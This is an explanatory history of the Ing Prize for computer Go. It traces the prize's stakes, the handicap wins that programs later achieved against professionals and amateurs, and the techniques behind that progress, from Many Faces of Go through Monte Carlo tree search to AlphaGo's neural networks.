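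It would help to know when the foundation chose 2000 as the prize's final year. If it did so in the mid-1980s, it may have thought fifteen years was long enough for a program to win the top prize. If it did so in 1997, it could hardly have expected to pay that prize, because no program had yet won with fewer than 13 stones and only four tournaments remained.

The steep rise in the sums fits all three explanations. A sponsor might offer more for the top stages because he thought they were difficult but possible, or because he wanted an impressive figure at little risk. If Ing thought there was a 1 percent chance of paying all of the last three prizes, and otherwise none of them, their expected cost was NT$700,000, the same as the combined listed value of the four prizes that programs won.

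Publicity is the best-supported motive, because it fits the foundation's purpose and Ing's sponsorship of professional Go. But publicity alone does not explain the thirteen smaller prizes, since one huge prize would have produced the same headlines. The foundation set the first stage at a level that programs failed to reach in the 1980s and reached in 1991, so it probably also wanted to encourage gradual progress. Ing could have had both motives without a firm view on whether a program would win the top prize by 2000.

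### Whether the money drew effort

The tournament between programs probably did more to attract programmers than the Ing Prize. 顏 and colleagues call the tournament one of the main reasons programs improved between 1986 and 1997, when the entrants gained about one rank a year. 顏 wrote one of those programs, so he knew the contest well but had a personal reason to think it mattered. The tournament's effect was probably largest in Taiwan, where most of the first entrants came from.

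The payments for beating humans were small and uncertain by comparison. They totaled no more than NT$700,000 over the whole period, and the large sums were out of reach. In 1997 even the tournament paid less than Japan's FOST Cup, whose winner was due to receive about US$17,000, compared with US$7,000 for the winner of the computer Ing Cup, according to The New York Times.

Programmers could also make money by selling their programs. A Go game for Nintendo by the British programmer Allan Scarff sold 140,000 copies, according to the British Go Association. 顏 and colleagues write that nine of the top ten programs at the 1998 FOST Cup were already on sale, and that more than ten teams or individuals were working full-time on Go programs by the end of the century. They credit both the contests and the market for the programs' steady improvement. The effects of the two are hard to separate because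 a tournament win was also good advertising.

Some work on computer Go had nothing to do with the Ing Prize. In a 2002 issue of the ICGA Journal, Ken Chen counted more than a dozen doctoral theses on the subject and noted that the Japanese government had included a Go program in its Fifth Generation project, a large national programme of computer research. Academic researchers developed the search method that later made programs much stronger in 2006, after the prize offer had ended.

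Chess had a similar prize. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered US$5,000 for a program of master strength, US$10,000 for one with a rating close to grandmaster level and US$100,000 for one that beat the world champion. Belle's makers won the US$5,000 in 1983, Deep Thought's won the US$10,000 in 1989, and Deep Blue's won the US$100,000 in 1997.

Fredkin's last prize was 20 times his first, while Ing's last prize was 400 times his first. Neither man had committed himself to a date, so the fact that only Fredkin's offer succeeded does not show that he was the better forecaster. Experts still disagreed about when a computer would beat the world chess champion after programs had won two of the three stages of Fredkin's prize. Allis wrote in his 1994 thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, that some people expected it to happen before 2000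 and others thought it would take decades.

The US$100,000 prize was probably not IBM's main reason for building Deep Blue either. The machine's 480 custom-designed processors must have cost far more than that to develop. No company made a comparable investment in a Go program while the Ing Prize was open, even though its top prize was more than ten times as large.

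## When programs reached the levels the prize had asked for

The lowest stage still open when the offer ended was nine stones. The first recorded win over a professional at that handicap came almost eight years later, in August 2008. By March 2012 programs had won at every handicap down to four stones. The table shows the first recorded win over a professional at each open stage, based on computer-go.info's list of games between humans and programs. Each score covers the games against that opponent at that handicap on that occasion, with the program's wins first.

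| Handicap in stones | Date | Program | Professional | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 1–0 |
| 8 | September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 1–0 |
| 7 | December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 1–0 |
| 6 | February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1-dan | 1–1 |
| 5 | August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 1–0 |
| 4 | March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 1–0 |
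| 3 | March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9-dan | 1–0 |
| 2 | June 2016 | Zen | Yoko Takemiya, 6-dan | 1–0 |
| First play | No recorded game | | | |
| Even | October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan | 5–0 |

The British Go Association dates the three-stone win to June 2013, when it says Zen beat a "top professional". But computer-go.info names the loser as Takuto Ooomote and gives no professional rank, only 9-dan on the online server Tygem, so the 2016 date is safer.

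AlphaGo won on even terms before any program had a recorded win over a professional at a handicap of two or three stones. It was far ahead of its rivals. In November 2015, while AlphaGo's win over Fan was still secret, the professional Lian Xiao beat a program called DolBaram after giving it four stones, and again after giving it five. DolBaram won when he gave it six.

Apart from AlphaGo's match, these were exhibition games, and most were single games rather than best-of-three matches like those for the Ing Prize. MoGo, a French program running on a borrowed supercomputer, beat Kim by only 1.5 points, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Beats Pro at U.S. Go Congress* (2008). Kim won their two other games, according to The Technium (2008). From September 2008 to February 2009, programs won 3 of 11 games against professionals at seven stones. In June 2011, more than two years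 after the first win at six stones, four professionals won six of eight games at that handicap. The dates in the table are probably somewhat earlier than when a program would have been likely to win a match against the same opponents.

The British Go Association also doubted how seriously professionals took these games. But Masaki Takemiya had plenty of time to think against Zen, with three hours for each game. He lost by 11 points when he gave the program a five-stone handicap and by 20 when he gave it four stones, and said he "had no idea that computer go had come this far".

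### Games against amateur 6-dans

Professionals were stronger than the young players in the handicap stages, so games against amateur 6-dans are a closer comparison.

In August 2009 the 6-dan Shen-Su Chang gave four stones to MoGo and won, then gave four to another program, Fuego, and lost. These results fit people's guesses that the programs were about 2-dan or 3-dan, since a player of that rank would take three or four stones from a 6-dan. Kim had put MoGo at "two or maybe three dan". After Crazy Stone's seven-stone win, Darren Cook thought the program might be 2-dan or 3-dan in Europe, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Defeats Pro At 7 Stones* (2008).

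Four years later the gap was about two stones. In July 2013 two 6-dans each split a pair of games with programs that had roughly that handicap. By 2014 and 2015 6-dans were playing programs without a handicap:

| Year | 6-dan | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Yoshikuni Tanaka (estimated rank) | Zen | 1–0 |
| 2014 | Franz-Josef Dickhut | Crazy Stone | 1–3 |
| 2015 | Franz-Josef Dickhut | Zen | 1–3 |
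| 2015 | Wen-Chih Chen | Zen | 2–1 |
| 2015 | Yung-Hao Hung | Zen | 0–1 |

The programs won five of these 13 games, whereas programs had lost all nine of their nine-stone games from 1998 to 2000. They were close to amateur 6-dan level, though probably still a little weaker. Computer-go.info also lists 17 even games between programs and 6-dans on one day in July 2013, of which the programs won nine. The site labels them as full-board games, but they were probably played on 9-by-9 boards, since the same players were giving the programs two stones on the full board that day.

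Dickhut lost the first game of each match by 1.5 points and then won the next three. Opponents were apparently still learning how to beat a program as they played it. The Ing Prize format would have limited this advantage, because three different people played one game each. By 2015, Zen or Crazy Stone might well have won a three-game match against 6-dan teenagers without a handicap.

### The trend from 1991 to 1997

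By late 1997, programs had been gaining about one stone a year in the challenge matches. At that rate, they would win with nine handicap stones in 1999, with two in 2006, and with only the first move in 2007. In 2008 they would reach even terms with the young players.

The programs got close in 2014 or 2015, six or seven years later than predicted. Their average gain after 1997 was about 0.6 stones a year. The prediction was not bad for an extrapolation from four wins by two programs against children of uncertain strength.

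Programs stalled for a long time and then improved suddenly, which the average doesn't show. The trend predicted a win with nine stones in 1999, so the 1998 loss at that handicap was consistent with it, but by 2000 a program should have been winning with eight. In 2005 Many Faces of Go still took 15 stones in an exhibition game against a 13-year-old boy of about 6-dan strength. It won, though Fotland thought the boy had been nervous about playing on a stage.

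David Doshay, who worked on another Go program, told the American Go E-Journal in August 2008 that programs had improved by "7 to 9 stones in the last few years". A month later, Crazy Stone won its eight-stone game on an eight-core computer that a programmer could have carried to a tournament. A program could therefore almost certainly have won the nine-stone prize by 2008, and perhaps a year earlier.

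### AlphaGo and the terms of the top prize

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 came close to meeting the terms for the NT$40 million prize. The foundation required four wins in seven games against a professional of its choice. AlphaGo and Lee played only five games, but AlphaGo won the first three and the last, which would have been enough to win a seven-game match.

The other conditions were similar. The foundation wanted the players to alternate colours, and they did, though only because Lee asked to take Black in the fifth game. Komi was 7½ points instead of Ing's 8, which made no difference because all five games ended in resignation. The main difference was time. Ing's rules gave each player three hours plus penalty time, while Lee had two hours followed by three one-minute overtime periods. Another hour might have helped him, but he lost the match by a wide margin.

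AlphaGo would not have qualified for the match, since it had won neither the computer Ing Cup nor the open handicap stages. It also ran on servers in the United States, while the 1998 rules on computer-go.info provided for programs to run on the organisers' machines or on ones that entrants brought.

It is less clear whether the October 2015 version would have been strong enough. It beat Fan, the European champion, 5–0 with an hour each, but won only three of five faster, informal games. That version might have beaten a newly qualified professional, but probably not a champion. Lee looked at its games against Fan and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones.

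### How a 1990s program chose a move

Many Faces of Go is a good example of why progress stalled, because its author published a detailed description of it. Fotland (1993), in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, described about 30,000 lines of code that he had written part-time over ten years. The program ranked 13-kyu in the United States. It chose a move roughly as follows:

1. It updated its description of the board, including which stones were connected, how safe each group was and how much influence each side had over nearby empty points.
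2. It estimated the score and picked out groups that needed urgent attack or defence. If it was more than 40 points ahead, it spent extra moves on making sure of big captures. If it was more than 20 behind, it tried unsound invasions.
3. It collected candidate moves from about 200 rules, a library of more than 36,000 corner moves and several hundred patterns. Each pattern specified which points in an 8-by-8 area had to be black, white or empty, and came with a set of moves to try there.
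4. It played the candidates out on an internal board and added follow-up moves until no group was in immediate danger.
5. It scored each resulting position. To do this, it searched local fights for captures, then gave every point a value between +1 and −1, depending on how firmly either side controlled it. It chose the move that led to the best total.

In a program description from around 1997, Fotland wrote that local searches could go up to 80 moves deep and covered about 10,000 positions a second. After the first five moves or so, the search tried only one or two alternatives at each turn. Full scoring was so slow that in 1993 the program scored fewer than 100 positions before each move, while a chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000.

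A faster computer would have let Fotland's program score more positions, but this would not have helped much because the scores were often wrong, particularly about which groups would live. Fotland deliberately kept the list of candidate moves short, since a longer one would have given the program more chances to choose a terrible move because it had badly overrated the resulting position. According to the British Go Association's history, processor speeds kept doubling, but the methods of the best programs of the time gained little from it.

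That left adding more knowledge, mostly by hand. Fotland tried to automate some of this work by having the program go through professional games and save a pattern whenever it had failed to consider the professional's move. This was much less useful than he expected, because many of those moves depended on stones outside the 8-by-8 area or on reading a fight many moves ahead.

The size of the board was only part of the problem. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, compared rough estimates of how many positions a computer would need to examine to solve different games. The figure was about 10⁸⁵ for Go on a 9-by-9 board and 10¹²³ for chess. Yet programs were far weaker than people at 9-by-9 Go, while Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. Bouzy and Cazenave blamed the difficulty of judging a Go position. They also mentioned that a very simple program with almost no knowledge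 of Go could beat complicated ones on the small board by playing random games.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Random games avoid the problem of judging an unfinished position. From that position, a program plays random moves for both sides until the board is full, then counts who won, which is easy. The share of wins over thousands of such games gives a rough estimate of how good the position is. According to 顏 and colleagues, the French researcher Bruno Bouzy combined this method with a search of the whole board from 2003, but without a large gain in strength.

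The missing part was a good way to decide which moves deserved more simulated games. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method for doing this, and Rémi Coulom developed a closely related one for Crazy Stone. In the standard version, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + C√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulated games that began with that move, w is how many of them the player won, N is the total number of games simulated from the position, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried.

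Suppose that C is 1 and the program has simulated 1,000 games. A move with a 55 percent win rate over 400 games scores 0.68. A move with a 40 percent win rate over 20 games scores 0.99, so the program tries it next. If its win rate is still 40 percent after 100 games, its score falls to about 0.66, and the program goes back to the better move. The program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies and to its own answers, so it searches deepest along the most promising lines. This method deliberately leaves out many moves. Plaat writes that earlier game programs had tried to check every move because a harmless-looking one could hide a deep attack.

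Unlike older programs, programs with Monte Carlo tree search could use more computing power to simulate more games and so play better. According to 顏 and colleagues, the commercial version of Zen reached 1-dan with 1,000 simulated games per move and nearly 4-dan or 5-dan with 10,000.

Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad but came fifth on the full board. A year later MoGo won every game in the full-board event. These programs had different strengths from the older ones. *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments*, a study of games from 2008, found that MoGo was weak in the corners and strong in close fighting. *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup* reports that in the final of that Japanese tournament, the older-style program Katsunari took all four corners against Crazy Stone but lost a large group in the centre and the game.

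Knowledge of Go still helped programs that used simulated games. Crazy Stone was winning 38 percent of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program. Coulom then had it learn from game records how much weight to give different patterns, which made the simulated moves more realistic and raised its win rate to 68 percent. When he also used the patterns to decide which moves to search first, the rate rose to 90 percent.

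Fotland added Monte Carlo tree search to Many Faces of Go and kept much of the old engine, according to Game AI Forum's *Many Faces of Go*. The program won all 12 of its full-board games at the 2008 Computer Olympiad. That September, running on a two-core machine, it won three of five even games against people ranked between 3-kyu and 5-kyu. In February 2009, running on 32 cores, it beat the professional James Kerwin with a seven-stone handicap, whereas in 1998 it had lost to three trainees with a nine-stone handicap.

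### What AlphaGo added

Progress against professionals then slowed again. Zen's four-stone win in March 2012 remained the best handicap result for four years. Programs could still improve by simulating more games, but the simulated games were full of poor moves, and there were too many plausible continuations to sample them all well.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. One of them, the policy network, estimated which moves a strong player was likely to make. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million moves from games between strong players on KGS, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The network served the same purpose as Fotland's rules and patterns, but nobody had to write rules for it, and it considered the whole board instead of an 8-by-8 area. By 2015,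 networks of this kind could predict an expert's move 55 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for earlier learning methods, according to 顏 and colleagues.

The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on positions from games AlphaGo had played against itself, whose results were known. During a search, AlphaGo used the policy network to focus on a few plausible moves, then combined the value network's estimate with the result of a simulated game. This gave it a usable way to evaluate unfinished positions, which programmers had been trying to write by hand since before the Ing Prize began.

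AlphaGo also had far more hardware than the Ing Prize programs, with 1,202 processors for the match against Fan. But hardware alone does not explain its lead, since MoGo had used 800 four-core machines in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap.

Other programmers were also using neural networks by then. At Japan's UEC Cup in March 2016, seven of the top eight programs used them, according to 顏 and colleagues, and three programs reached the top 16 using networks without search. Zen finished in the top two and beat Kobayashi with three stones a few days later. It won its first two-stone game against a professional in June. In August it lost another two-stone game to the 9-dan Chun-Hsun Chou, running without a graphics processor or a value network.
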